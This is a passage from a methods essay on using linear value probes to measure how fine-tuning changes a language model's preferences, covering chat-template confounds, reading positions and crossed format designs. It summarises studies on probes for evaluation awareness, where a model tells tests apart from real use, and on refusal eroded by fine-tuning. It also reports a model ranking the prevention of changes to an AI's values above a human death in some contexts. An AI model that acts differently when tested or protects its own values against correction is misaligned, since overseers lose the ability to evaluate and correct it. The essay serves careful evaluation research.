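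A feature can be active without affecting the output, so they also ran a replacement experiment. They recorded both models' activations at a middle layer on 512 conversations. They kept the chat model's activations at template tokens, substituted the base model's at all other tokens, and ran the chat model's remaining layers on this mixture. They then compared the next-token probabilities with those of the unmodified chat model using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.

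The mixture's divergence from the chat model was 0.239 over whole replies and 0.507 over the second to tenth tokens. The latter range leaves out the first token because the last template token predicts it directly, so the mixture would have matched the chat model almost perfectly there. For comparison, another test added the more chat-specific half of a set of features to the base activations, which removed 50% of the divergence in the opening tokens. Keeping the chat model's activations at the template tokens alone did at least as well, so it recovers roughly half of the difference in how replies begin.

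Replacing the activations at the template tokens closes more of the gap at the start of a reply than later on. With base activations everywhere, the divergence in the opening tokens was more than three times that in whole replies. After the replacement, it was only about twice as large. The experiment covers one small model at one layer. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in new places, which Galichin and colleagues call feature drift. Either change would be enough to alter a probe's reading.

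In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) found a similar concentration when they studied refusal in six chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length. While a model processed the harmful request, they replaced some of the information that its last token draws from earlier tokens with the corresponding information from the harmless request. They then used a probe to measure how inclined the model was to comply. Replacing information from the template tokens in a few attention heads had a much larger effect than replacing information from the request itself. In most models, this was true even when they included many more heads for the request.

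In these models, refusal apparently depends more on a summary held at the template tokens than on the words of the request. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, one attention head focused on the noun "tea" in a harmless request but on the template's word "assistant" in a harmful one. Gilg and colleagues fitted their probe on tasks that include many harmful requests, so a probe like theirs may partly read this summary, even though refusal is not the same as low value.

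Gilg and colleagues also have direct evidence that activations at the end-of-turn token affect a model's choices. They gave Gemma-3-27B two tasks in one order, copied the activations from that token, and pasted them into a prompt with the same tasks in the opposite order. This reversed the model's choice in 57% of 9,611 cases. In a smaller set of 200 cases, the rate was about 84%. It fell to 75% when they changed the labels from letters to numbers, and to 31% when they replaced both tasks with unrelated ones.

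The end-of-turn token therefore seems to store both which task the model prefers and which slot that task is in. A run like the citizens' assembly, which trains the model to answer "A" or "B" after every question, could easily change how the model stores the slot. If the probe's direction overlaps with the slot information, readings on complete forced-choice questions will change for a reason unrelated to value. Prompts with a single outcome avoid this problem, and averaging over both orders of the tasks should reduce it.

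### How the two models differ in their experience of the template

How much the template distorts a comparison depends on what each model has learned about the template. When the original model is a base model and the fine-tuned model is its chat version, the chat version has learned how the template tokens are used, while the base model has learned almost nothing about them. The chat model's reading on those tokens therefore includes everything that chat training taught it to do there. Tsatsos avoided this by using raw text when comparing base models with their successors.

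More often, the original model is already a chat model and the further training uses the same chat template. Both models have then been trained on the markup, but the further training can still change how the model processes it. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, isolated this effect by training copies of three small chat models on the same harmless instructions, with and without the chat template. The training used reference answers and a larger model's token probabilities, a method called knowledge distillation.

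Budathoki and colleagues then ran the original model and both copies in the chat template. For each one, they calculated a refusal direction, which points from the average activation on harmless prompts to the average on harmful ones, and measured the gap between the two averages.

| Model | Training format | Cosine with original direction | Gap before → after | Separation kept along original direction |
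|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Chat template | 0.53 | 369 → 176 | 25% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Raw text | 0.99 | 369 → 356 | 96% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Chat template | 0.75 | 20.4 → 18.5 | 68% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Raw text | 0.97 | 20.4 → 20.9 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Chat template | 0.54 | 118 → 83 | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Raw text | 0.99 | 118 → 111 | 93% |

The last column is the new gap times the cosine, divided by the old gap. If both figures come from the same layer, it shows how much of the original separation a frozen probe along the original direction would still detect. For Gemma, using the chat template in training reduced this share from 96% to 25%, although the instructions and answers were the same.

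The internal change came with a change in behaviour, so it should not be dismissed as an artefact of the template. The Gemma copy trained in the template complied with 51% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, a safety test, compared with 19% for the copy trained on raw text and 16% for the original. The training format seems to determine how strongly the effects of training appear in the chat template.

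The copies trained on raw text are the remaining case, in which the fine-tuning format differs from the test format. After training, Gemma's rate of compliance with SORRY-Bench requests had risen by only 3 percentage points in the chat template but by 21 in raw text. Qwen's had fallen by 1 point in the template and risen by 13 in raw text. Across the three models and two safety tests, the rise was larger in raw text in five of six comparisons. A researcher who read these models only in the chat template could easily conclude that training had done very little.

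Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro and Char*, studied how the same kind of mismatch affects task performance. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B and successive checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a small model with a public training history, on tasks such as summarizing and detecting paraphrases. They then tested the models with the fine-tuning format, with a plain-language instruction, and with only the input and output. The last format gave the worst results. Matching the fine-tuning format was important for early OLMo checkpoints, but with more pre-training, a plain instruction worked about as well.

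Larger models with longer pre-training may therefore be less sensitive to format changes than the small models Budathoki and colleagues tested. However, Sun and Dredze measured performance, which can stay the same while activations shift.

### Which text to give the two models

The table shows the prompt "Global poverty falls by a tenth" as raw text and in a template like Gemma's, assuming that each word is one token.

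| Part of the prompt | Raw text | Chat template | Possible reading position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker for the start of the text | Token 1 | Token 1 | |
| Marker that opens a turn, "user", line break | Absent | Tokens 2–4 | |
| "Global poverty falls by a" | Tokens 2–6 | Tokens 5–9 | |
| "tenth" | Token 7 | Token 10 | Last item token |
| Marker that closes the user's turn | Absent | Token 11 | End-of-turn token |
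| Line break, marker that opens a turn | Absent | Tokens 12–13 | |
| "model" | Absent | Token 14 | Assistant header |
| Line break | Absent | Token 15 | Assistant header, last token |

The token "tenth" is the only reading position that both versions share. Software that reads the last token would read "tenth" in one version and a line break in the other, so the position needs to be defined without counting from the end.

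There are three reasonable ways to render the prompts:

| Rendering | Same for both models | Not the same | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text for both | Every token | How unusual it is for each model to receive bare text | Does the model process this text differently after training? |
| One shared template | Every token | How much training each model has had on the template | What changes if a user sends the same message through the same software? |
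| Each model's native template | Each model runs in the format it was tuned for | The tokens around the message | How do the two models differ in normal use? |

Native templates seem the fairest choice, but they combine the effect of training with the effect of the markup. Let R₀(f) be the original model's reading in format f and R₁(f) the fine-tuned model's, with f₀ and f₁ as their native formats. The difference between the native readings is

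R₁(f₁) − R₀(f₀) = [R₁(f₁) − R₀(f₁)] + [R₀(f₁) − R₀(f₀)]

Training causes the change in the first bracket, and the format causes the change in the second, which involves only the original model. The second change can be larger, as it is in Budathoki and colleagues' figures for Llama's behaviour on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. The original model complied with 12.2% of the requests in the chat template and 35.4% in raw text, and the copy trained on raw text complied with 33.3% in raw text. The format therefore raised compliance by about 23 points, and training lowered it by about 2. Comparing only the original in the chat template with the trained copy in raw text would make it look as if training had made the model much less safe.

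Measuring the effect of training in the chat template, where the copy complied with 29.8%, is equally valid. By that measure, training accounts for 17.6 points and the format for 3.5. The two results disagree because the effect of training depends on the format, and no choice of format removes that dependence. A researcher who uses native templates should therefore also run each model in the other's format and report all four readings.

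When a chat model has been fine-tuned further in its own template, it usually makes sense to use that template for both models in the main comparison, because the tokens are identical and the setting is realistic. Raw text is better for comparing a base model with its chat version. If the model was fine-tuned in one format but people use it in another, neither format is enough alone. The researcher should fit and test the probe on prompts in the same format, because a probe fitted on end-of-turn activations may not measure the same thing on the last word of a raw sentence.

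### Which token to read

Probes usually work better on later tokens. In *Monkey Jump* (2026), a linear classifier identified a text's task correctly 82% to 90% of the time at the last token, but only 47% to 57% at the thirtieth token from the end. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained probes at 20 points along the prompts of four reasoning models to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. The probes were weak over most of the prompt and improved sharply near its end.

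The choice of token after the message may not matter much for accuracy. Gilg and colleagues tried the end-of-turn token, the word that names the assistant's role and the final line break. On Gemma-3-27B, the correlations with held-out utilities differed by less than 0.01 across these three positions. An average over the task's own tokens did visibly worse. On Qwen-3.5-122B, Gilg and colleagues used the final token of the prompt because the two later positions were slightly better than the end-of-turn token.

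*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports the opposite for a probe that separates short-term from long-term choices in a Qwen3 model. Accuracy was about 93% at the final line break and 99.2% at the last token of the choice. The steering vector, which represents the difference between the two kinds of choice, was 2.62 long at the line break and 30.30 at the last token of the choice. The results probably differ because the words of a choice directly reveal whether it is short-term, whereas a preference depends on how the model interprets the whole task.

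The lengths matter for a before-and-after comparison because a shift of 3 units along the probe's direction would exceed the whole difference at the line break but be only a tenth of the difference at the choice. But fine-tuning might cause smaller shifts at the line break, so high accuracy in the original model doesn't show which position is safer.

The token position can even determine whether a change in preferences is visible. Gilg and colleagues wrote the start of a reply that carried out a harmful or a harmless task, and read the probe at the end of that reply. With no persona prompt, Gemma's readings were 4.52 lower for harmful tasks than for harmless ones. With a prompt describing an evil character, they were 1.15 higher. At the end of the user's turn, the same prompt narrowed the difference but didn't reverse it, so an evaluator who read the probe only there would have missed the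 reversal. On Qwen, the difference didn't reverse at either position.

| Position | What stays the same | What doesn't | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last item token | The item up to that point, in every format | The word itself, from one item to the next | How does the model represent the item before it prepares a reply? |
| End-of-turn token | The token, in every prompt with that template | What each model has learned to store there | How does the model sum up the whole message? |
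| Assistant header | The token, in every prompt with that template | The reply that each model is about to begin | What evaluation is available as the reply starts? |
| Average over the item | The set of tokens, in both models | The weight of each token, which is smaller in longer items | How does the model represent the item on average as it processes it? |

The reading at the assistant header is the most likely to be affected by changes in how replies begin. After the assembly run, a model might prepare to answer "A" or "B" even when the prompt is a single outcome with no question, and this could change the reading. The reading at the last item token is less likely to be affected, but the model may not yet have combined the item's tokens into an evaluation. This token also comes after the opening of the template, so the template can still affect its reading.

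Averaging has a convenient property. Because a probe is linear, applying it to the average activation of n tokens gives the average of the n separate readings:

w·[(h₁ + … + hₙ)/n] + b = [(w·h₁ + b) + … + (w·hₙ + b)]/n

The researcher can therefore see which words contributed to a change. Max pooling doesn't allow this, because it takes the largest value in each entry across all tokens and so combines parts of different activations. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) nevertheless found it the best method for detecting social and governance topics in company-related text, while the last token was best for environmental ones. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) captured a text's language better with averages than with the last token, and attributes the last token's weaker results to punctuation and position effects at the end. Averaging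 suits language because every word belongs to a language, but value usually depends on how the words combine. In "Global poverty falls by a tenth", the first two words alone suggest something bad, although the whole sentence describes something good.

Researchers should choose the token position using the original model, before taking any readings from the fine-tuned one, because picking the position with the largest change would exaggerate the result. If several positions predict the original utilities about equally well, readings from more than one are worth reporting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fine-tuning raises the poverty reading by 2.0 at the assistant header and by 0.3 at the last item token. This difference, which the header reading alone would not show, could come from a change in how the model starts a reply or from an evaluation that forms only after the message ends.

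### Differences that nobody chose

Even when both models are meant to receive the same prompt, the software may give them different tokens. Small differences in markup can change a model's behavior. When Budathoki and colleagues removed the markers for the start of the text and the ends of turns, the untuned Qwen model complied with 32.4% of HarmBench requests, up from 17.7%. Removing the role names instead raised the rate to 48.8%. The corresponding rates for Llama were 12.2%, 16.4% and 22.3%. A value probe's readings might change less, but the researcher can easily rule out these differences before taking any.

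| Silent difference | How it can arise | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt | One template adds standing instructions when the researcher supplies none | Supply the same system prompt to both models, or explicitly supply an empty one |
| Inserted date | A template writes the current date into the prompt, and the two models run on different days | Set a fixed date |
| Doubled start token | The template adds a start marker and the tokenizer adds another | Count the start markers in the final list of tokens |
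| Whitespace | One template trims spaces or line breaks around the message and the other keeps them | Compare tokens rather than printed text |
| Reasoning tags | A template for a reasoning model opens, or opens and closes, a block for its thinking | Use the same reasoning setting and define the reading position relative to the message |
| Revised template file | The fine-tuned model comes with a newer template than the original | Save one template file with the experiment and load it for both models |

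The system prompt is easy to overlook because it may never appear in the researcher's code. A Qwen prompt printed in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) opens with a line that describes the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud. If only one of the two models receives such a line, its effect becomes part of the measured difference between them. That effect may be small. Gilg and colleagues measured Gemma's utilities for 200 tasks with and without "You are a helpful assistant", and the two sets correlated at 0.975. But, as with AUC, a high correlation doesn't show that a probe's readings would stay at the same level.

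Reasoning tags can change the reading position as well as the text. If the template adds a tag after the assistant header, the prompt no longer ends with the line break on which the researcher fitted the probe. A frozen probe would still return a number at the new last token, with nothing to indicate the mistake.

For a shared rendering, the simplest safeguard is to save the token IDs that each model receives, check that the two lists are identical, and print the token at the reading position for a few prompts. With native templates the lists will differ, so the researcher should check that the message itself has the same tokens in both and that every remaining difference is meant to be part of the comparison.

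## Testing whether the result survives a change of format

Even when both models receive identical tokens, fine-tuning may raise the poverty readings in one format and not in another. To find out, the researcher puts every item into every format, runs all of these prompts through both models, and works out the change for each format separately. For N items, the average change in format f is

D(f) = (1/N) Σᵢ [R₁(i, f) − R₀(i, f)]

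where R₀(i, f) and R₁(i, f) are the original and fine-tuned models' readings for item i in format f. Statisticians call this a crossed design because it contains every combination of item, format and model.

### Which format effects cancel

Changing the format can shift probe readings even without fine-tuning. In the invented example below, switching to raw text lowers the original model's average poverty reading from 0.8 to 0.3. The last two columns show two ways the fine-tuned model might behave.

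| Model | Trained format | Raw text, same shift in both models | Raw text, different shift in each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Fine-tuned | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Change | 1.2 | 1.2 | −0.3 |

If raw text lowers the readings by 0.5 in both models, the shift cancels and the change is 1.2 in either format. If raw text lowers the original model's readings by 0.5 and the fine-tuned model's by 2.0, the change in raw text is −0.3. The difference of 1.5 between the two shifts is a model-by-format interaction. More items won't average it out, because it affects every item in that format.

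In Budathoki and colleagues' Llama model, the effect of training depended on the format: training made the model more compliant with harmful requests in the chat template but not in raw text.

A format can also rescale readings instead of shifting them, and then subtracting one model's readings from the other's doesn't remove the format's effect. If raw text halves every reading in both models, a change of 1.2 becomes 0.6, even though the fine-tuning is the same. To check for this, the researcher can compare how widely the original model's readings spread across outcomes in each format. Dividing each change by the spread for its format makes the changes easier to compare.

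### How much the wording can matter

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows how far an interaction can distort a probe result. The study concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually build a probe for it by subtracting the average activation on prompts that suggest ordinary use from the average on prompts that announce a test. They then measure how well this direction separates the two kinds of prompt in a labelled set. The score is the AUC's largest distance from 0.5 across layers. Chaudhary and colleagues had reported that larger models score higher, and Manek had reported the opposite.

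The method doesn't specify how a prompt should announce a test, so Noël combined six descriptions of a test with six of ordinary use to make 36 pairs of framings, all wrapped around the same task text. Noël built a direction from each pair in four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and scored every direction on the same 400 prompts. The correlation between score and model size (on a logarithmic scale) ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 across the pairs. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15, and both published results lie within the range.

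Changing one description in a pair was enough to reverse the trend. In one description of a test, Noël told the model that an oversight team was watching the session, and he contrasted this description with three others. The correlation was +0.94 when the other description was of an agent partway through a job, −0.02 when it was of a model serving requests from an app, and −0.82 when it was of a private everyday chat.

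A correlation across four models can easily be large by chance, so the wide range proves little by itself. Noël calculates that if the trends were pure noise, the six descriptions of a test would produce both positive and negative trends 83% of the time. A better test is whether a pair of framings gives the same trend on different data. When Noël split the scoring prompts in half and calculated each pair's slope on both halves, the two sets correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after a correction for using only half the prompts. The wording therefore had a reproducible effect on the trend.

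Noël then divided the variance in the scores among its sources. Differences between models accounted for only 0.8%. The framing-by-model component, which reflects how differently the framings rank the models, was 13.4 times as large as the item-by-model component. Adding framings would therefore make the ranking a good deal more reliable, while adding items would make almost no difference.

Another analysis added 12 versions of the software pipeline, all consistent with the published descriptions of the method. They differed in which layers they searched, whether they skipped start markers and whitespace, whether they truncated long prompts, and how they encoded line breaks. These unstated choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source. During the project, a data file with the wrong kind of line break reversed the sign of a main result.

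The exact shares apply only to the Qwen2.5 models. Noël repeated the experiment on six Qwen3 and four OLMo-2 models and again found correlations of both signs. But the model's share of the variance rose to 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2, and the ratio fell from 13.4 to 7.7 and 2.1, respectively. In all three families, the framing-by-model component was still larger than the model's own.

### How many formats to use

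Noël's analysis comes from generalizability theory. As *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains, the theory asks how far a score obtained under one set of conditions generalizes to other conditions that the researcher considers equally acceptable. For rankings of models, the answer is a coefficient between 0 and 1:

Eρ² = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘᵥ/k + σ²ₘᵢ/n + σ²ᵣ/(kn))

Here σ²ₘ is the variance between models, σ²ₘᵥ the framing-by-model component, σ²ₘᵢ the item-by-model component and σ²ᵣ the remainder. The researcher averages over k framings and n groups of items. A value near 1 means that a different choice of framings and items would rank the models similarly. The formula leaves out framing effects that are equal for all models, because they can't change the ranking.

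Suppose the four variances are 1, 2, 0.15 and 0.3. These numbers are invented, but their ratio of framing to item effects is close to Noël's. With one framing and one group of items, the coefficient is 1/3.45, or 0.29. Increasing the groups of items to nine raises it only to 0.33, while using nine framings with one group of items raises it to 0.71.

Noël measured a far lower coefficient, 0.018, for the usual design with one framing. With unlimited items it would approach 0.021. With unlimited framings and the same number of items it would approach 0.541, still below the conventional target of 0.80.

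The study nevertheless estimates that about nine framings would reach the target, assuming that the models differ as much as their published scores suggest. The spread of those scores was 0.102, but it fell to 0.023 when Noël averaged each model's scores over all 36 framings. The estimate for the OLMo-2 models was ten framings and didn't need that assumption, because the measured differences between them were larger. Nine may still be too few, since 56 descriptions of a test were needed in an analysis that treated the test and ordinary-use descriptions as separate sources of variation.

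Noël compared models of different sizes, so applying any of these numbers to a comparison before and after fine-tuning is an inference. The interaction could be smaller between an original model and its fine-tuned version, because most of their weights are the same or nearly the same. But fine-tuning in a single format could make it larger.

Noël varied the prompts used to build the probe, whereas a frozen value probe stays fixed and is applied to different prompts. A refitted probe is closer to Noël's case, because the researcher has to use some format to elicit the choices it is fitted on. That format could change the probe's direction a great deal. In Noël's data, two directions built from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37.

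With only two models, the coefficient is also almost impossible to estimate. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.251 for the safety scores of five models on four benchmarks, run inside four kinds of surrounding software. The 95% interval runs from 0.000 to 0.879, so the scores could be anywhere from completely unreliable to very reliable. For a single before-and-after pair, it is more useful to treat the changes D(f) as the data and look at how much they vary.

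### An example with four formats

Suppose a researcher tests 100 poverty outcomes in four formats. Two of the formats are questions that pair each outcome with the same neutral alternative, in both orders.

| Format | Used in fine-tuning? | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Trained question, chat template | Yes | 1.2 |
| New question wording, chat template | Template only | 0.9 |
| Outcome alone, chat template | Template only | 1.0 |
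| Outcome alone, raw text | No | −0.3 |

If the change in the first row varies between outcomes with a standard deviation of 0.6, its standard error is 0.06 and the 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 1.3, well above zero. This interval accounts for the choice of outcomes but not the choice of format, so a different format could give a change outside it.

To allow for the choice of format, the researcher treats the four averages as four observations. Their mean is 0.7 and their standard deviation is 0.68, so the standard error is 0.68/√4 = 0.34. With four observations, the 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors on either side of the mean, from about −0.4 to 1.8. The data are therefore compatible with no average change, or a small fall, across formats of this kind.

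This calculation treats the formats as a random sample of those the claim covers. Researchers rarely choose formats at random, so the interval is a rough guide. If the claim is only about the average of these four formats, the uncertainty comes from the outcomes alone and is about ±0.1.

Dropping the raw-text result would give a mean of 1.0 and an interval from about 0.7 to 1.4. This summary is reasonable for a claim about the chat template, provided the researcher also reports the raw-text result, but it would be misleading as evidence that the model's values changed in general.

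Raw text is the only one of the four formats without the template, which may be why its result is different, but a single exception could have another cause. Testing more formats without the template would help to settle this and would also narrow the interval. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, seven formats would be just enough for the interval to exclude zero.

Nine formats made by combining three question wordings with three templates provide less evidence than nine independent formats, because they reuse the same wordings and templates. When Noël treated 36 combinations as independent framings, the coefficient for the full design was 0.629. It fell to 0.257 when the analysis accounted for how the combinations were built. To get a realistic margin of error, the researcher should resample wordings and templates separately.

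### Choosing and reporting the formats

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* calls the definition of an acceptable prompt "a substantive decision, not a technical one". A claim about a chat assistant's behaviour may not need to cover raw text, but a claim that fine-tuning changed the model's values in general should cover formats that look quite unlike the training data. The researcher should decide which prompts are acceptable before taking any readings from the fine-tuned model.

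Paraphrasing the question may be a weak test. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of countries on questions such as which has the better vibes or is more democratic. They posed the questions either on their own or within a writing task, which was a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. In Llama-3.3-70B, changing the writing task significantly altered the choices in 37% of comparisons, versus 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the randomness of the model's sampling. A set of formats should therefore vary the task around the question as well as its wording.

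The table suggests features to vary, for a model fine-tuned on questions like those in the citizens' assembly run.

| Feature | As in fine-tuning | Untrained alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Question wording | The trained question | Wordings held out of the data |
| Type of answer | The letter A or B | A number, the outcome's name, no answer requested |
| Surrounding task | None | Writing an article, planning a project |
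| Markup | The chat template | Raw text, the template with a different system prompt |
| Preceding text | None | Unrelated text of various lengths |

The test set should include the format used in fine-tuning, because it shows how large the change is where it should be easiest to find. Most of the other formats should be ones not used in fine-tuning. Otherwise the average mainly describes the fine-tuning format.

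A format that presents two options should be tested with them in both orders. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) found that each question wording has its own bias toward the first or second option. A wording that favours the first of two names is also likely to favour the first of two cities. Commands seemed especially prone to favour the first option. A correction for order bias estimated in one format may therefore be wrong for another.

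*Mind the Gap* (2026) gives an example to follow when writing question variants. It uses five templates to ask about pairs of conflicting values, treats both values symmetrically in each template, and combines the answers so that no single phrasing determines the result.

The probe may work poorly in some formats even before fine-tuning. The researcher can exclude a format if the probe fails to predict the original model's choices in it, but should set the cut-off in advance and apply it before seeing any fine-tuned readings. The results should report the change in readings separately for every remaining format. Noël likewise recommends reporting the score for every framing instead of a summary, along with the pipeline choices that descriptions usually omit.

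Repeating the same prompt can't replace testing more formats. According to *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, agreement between repeated runs generalizes only to that prompt and that model. Repetition is even less useful for probe readings, because the same tokens give essentially the same activation every time.

### When a probe has learned the format

The value of −0.3 in raw text could mean that the probe doesn't work in that format. This can happen if format and label were correlated in the probe's training data.

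In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested this with probes for evaluation awareness on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard training data contrast benchmark questions with users' chat messages, so the evaluation prompts also look like exam questions. Devbunova added the two missing combinations by having a language model rewrite chat messages as benchmark questions and by using opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as conversational evaluation prompts. The table gives the share of each kind of prompt that the probes classified as evaluation.

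| Prompts | Correct label | Standard training | Paired training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational evaluation prompts | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat messages | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to recognise benchmark questions. Rewriting the chat messages in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to structure rather than style. Paired training on all four kinds of prompt corrected most of the errors.

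It is less certain that the paired probe fixes the failure than that the failure occurs, because Devbunova tested the paired probe on new prompts from the same four collections. The probe may have learned to recognise those collections. A test on a fifth collection would be more convincing.

A researcher could use the same approach to make a value probe more robust, by fitting it on several formats that each include outcomes of high and low utility. Form and utility are partly linked in Gilg and colleagues' data, where the harmful requests all come from one source, so testing their probe on new formats would help show how much it relies on that link.

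Statistically removing format from the activations is a weaker remedy. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abduction is inference to the best explanation). Each kind of problem came from a different benchmark. At layer 32, the probe was 100% accurate. They then used a regression to remove everything in the activations that they could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the reply. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%; guessing would give 33.3%.

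Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the probe had detected only format. But the benchmark and the reasoning label were the same variable in their data, so the regression would have removed any difference between the three classes' average activations, whatever its source. They acknowledge that this may have discarded genuine signal. The experiment shows only that reasoning and format can't be distinguished in their data, which is a weaker result than they claim in their title. If all the high-value outcomes in a value study appear in one format and all the low-value ones in another, no later adjustment can separate value from format. The crossed design avoids this by putting every outcome in every format.

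A probe can also fail in a new context without this kind of confusion. Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, studied a frozen copy of Gemma 2 2B as it labelled online comments as toxic, threatening and so on. They trained probes to predict the correct labels from activations under a basic instruction. Under that instruction, the probes scored between 0.77 and 0.83 on a measure where 1 is perfect. When the same comments were accompanied by an optimized instruction or a set of learned vectors, the scores fell to between 0.16 and 0.73. New probes trained in each context scored between 0.74 and 0.80, so the activations still contained information about the correct labels.

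Aleksandrov and colleagues also tested padding that added as much context as an optimized prompt but didn't help with the task. They report that padding alone degraded the old probes in a similar way, though they give no separate figure. The model's weights stayed the same in all these tests, so if a probe works in a short format and fails in a long one, the extra text alone may explain the failure.

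This is a reason to include a padded format in a before-and-after comparison. If padding affects both models' readings equally, the effect will cancel. If the change in the readings differs between the padded and unpadded versions, the amount of context affects the result, even though the question is the same.

Noël also checked whether a probe's score reflects what it is supposed to measure. Word counts alone separated the 400 scoring prompts with an AUC of 0.993. Noël built directions from Manek's data after randomly flipping the sign of each item's contribution, which destroys the intended meaning. These directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

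For a value probe, the researcher can shuffle the utilities among the training items, fit new probes, and scale their readings to the same spread as the real probe's. If the shuffled probes' readings also often change by 1.2 on the poverty prompts, the real probe's change of 1.2 is weak evidence about value.

### Telling a failing probe from a shifting preference

The readings may also vary between formats because the model's choices vary. Trhlik and colleagues tested this by measuring utilities for 50 outcomes, including lives saved, sums of money and events such as nuclear war. They asked about every pair ten times in each order in each of their five contexts, for a total of 122,500 choices per model.

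The outcomes stayed in broadly the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8% of them changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Utility ratios varied more. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across contexts was 2.47 times the smallest, so a model that valued one outcome four times as highly as another in one context might value it about ten times as highly in another. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in six of seven world regions, but it did so in none when given only the bare question.

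Trhlik and colleagues didn't try to determine whether the models' preferences shifted or the models guessed differently about what the user wanted. In either case, a good value probe should give different readings in different contexts, and a researcher who expected the readings to match would wrongly blame the probe.

To tell these cases apart, the researcher can ask both models for their choices again in each format and fit new utilities. If a format presents an outcome without a question, the researcher can add a question while keeping the markup, system prompt and surrounding task the same. The utilities also need a common scale. Trhlik and colleagues fixed the utility of "no change" at zero in every context. Dividing by the utility of a second reference outcome, such as a gain of $1 million, would also fix the unit, provided that outcome's value is fairly stable.

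| Change in the reading | Change in the utility | Likely explanation in that format |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Fine-tuning changed the preference |
| Rises | Stays the same | The probe is picking up something other than preference |
| Stays the same | Rises | The probe misses the change, or fine-tuning taught a habit of answering |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | No sign of a change |

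A single outcome is noisy, so the researcher should also check how well the readings predict the new utilities across all outcomes. This correlation needs a baseline, because a probe that reflected only the original preferences would still do well if most of them had survived. Gilg and colleagues therefore used the original utilities as their baseline. They gave the model instructions such as "you hate cheese" before tasks like a maths problem about cheese, and refitted the utilities under each instruction. The probe predicted the new utilities better than the original utilities did. Changes in its readings also correlated with changes in choices at 0.86, and at 0.88 when the instruction also expressed an opposite attitude to the type of task.

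In the four-format example, suppose the readings correlate with the fine-tuned model's new utilities at 0.8 in the three chat formats but at 0.1 in raw text, down from 0.8 before fine-tuning. Then the probe has stopped working in raw text, and the −0.3 is weak evidence about the model's values. If the correlation in raw text is still 0.8 and the utility of less poverty has fallen slightly there, the −0.3 is probably real, and fine-tuning changed the preference only within the chat template.

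A model's choices can also reflect a trained habit of answering, so agreement between its probe readings and its choices is more convincing when the format requires a different type of answer from the one used in training.

An experiment by Gilg and colleagues left out part of the crossed design, so it cannot separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to behave like a sadist and applied a frozen probe from the original model. The probe's readings correlated with the sadist's utilities at only −0.10, whereas a probe trained on the sadist's own activations reached 0.71. But they recorded the sadist's activations with a prompt describing a sadistic character and the original model's without one, so both the weights and the prompt had changed. In Gemma-3-27B, character prompts alone typically left correlations of 0.4 to 0.7, which suggests that the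 weights were the cause, but that evidence comes from a different model. Running the original model with the character prompt and the fine-tuned model without it would show how much each change contributed to the failure.

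## Using control prompts and control fine-tunes to isolate a change in values

Some effects of fine-tuning appear in every format, so averaging over more formats can't remove them. If such an effect adds 0.5 to a reading in the chat template, in raw text and in an essay task, the average over the three is also 0.5 too high. To remove it, the researcher needs a comparison that shows every effect of the training except the change in values. The researcher can compare the target prompts with other prompts in the same two models, or fine-tune another model in the same way on data that don't teach the target values.

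### Subtracting the change on control prompts

A *control prompt* matches a target prompt in format and familiarity but describes something whose value the fine-tuning should leave alone. If the training concerns poverty, "A town gets a library" could serve as a control. The *difference-in-differences* is the average change on the target prompts minus the average change on the control prompts:

DiD = (1/n_T) Σ_T Δ(x) − (1/n_C) Σ_C Δ(x)

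The first sum runs over the n_T targets and the second over the n_C controls. As before, Δ(x) is the fine-tuned model's reading minus the original model's. The table completes the running example for prompts in the trained chat format.

| Prompts | Fingerprint | Template | Familiarity | Value | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
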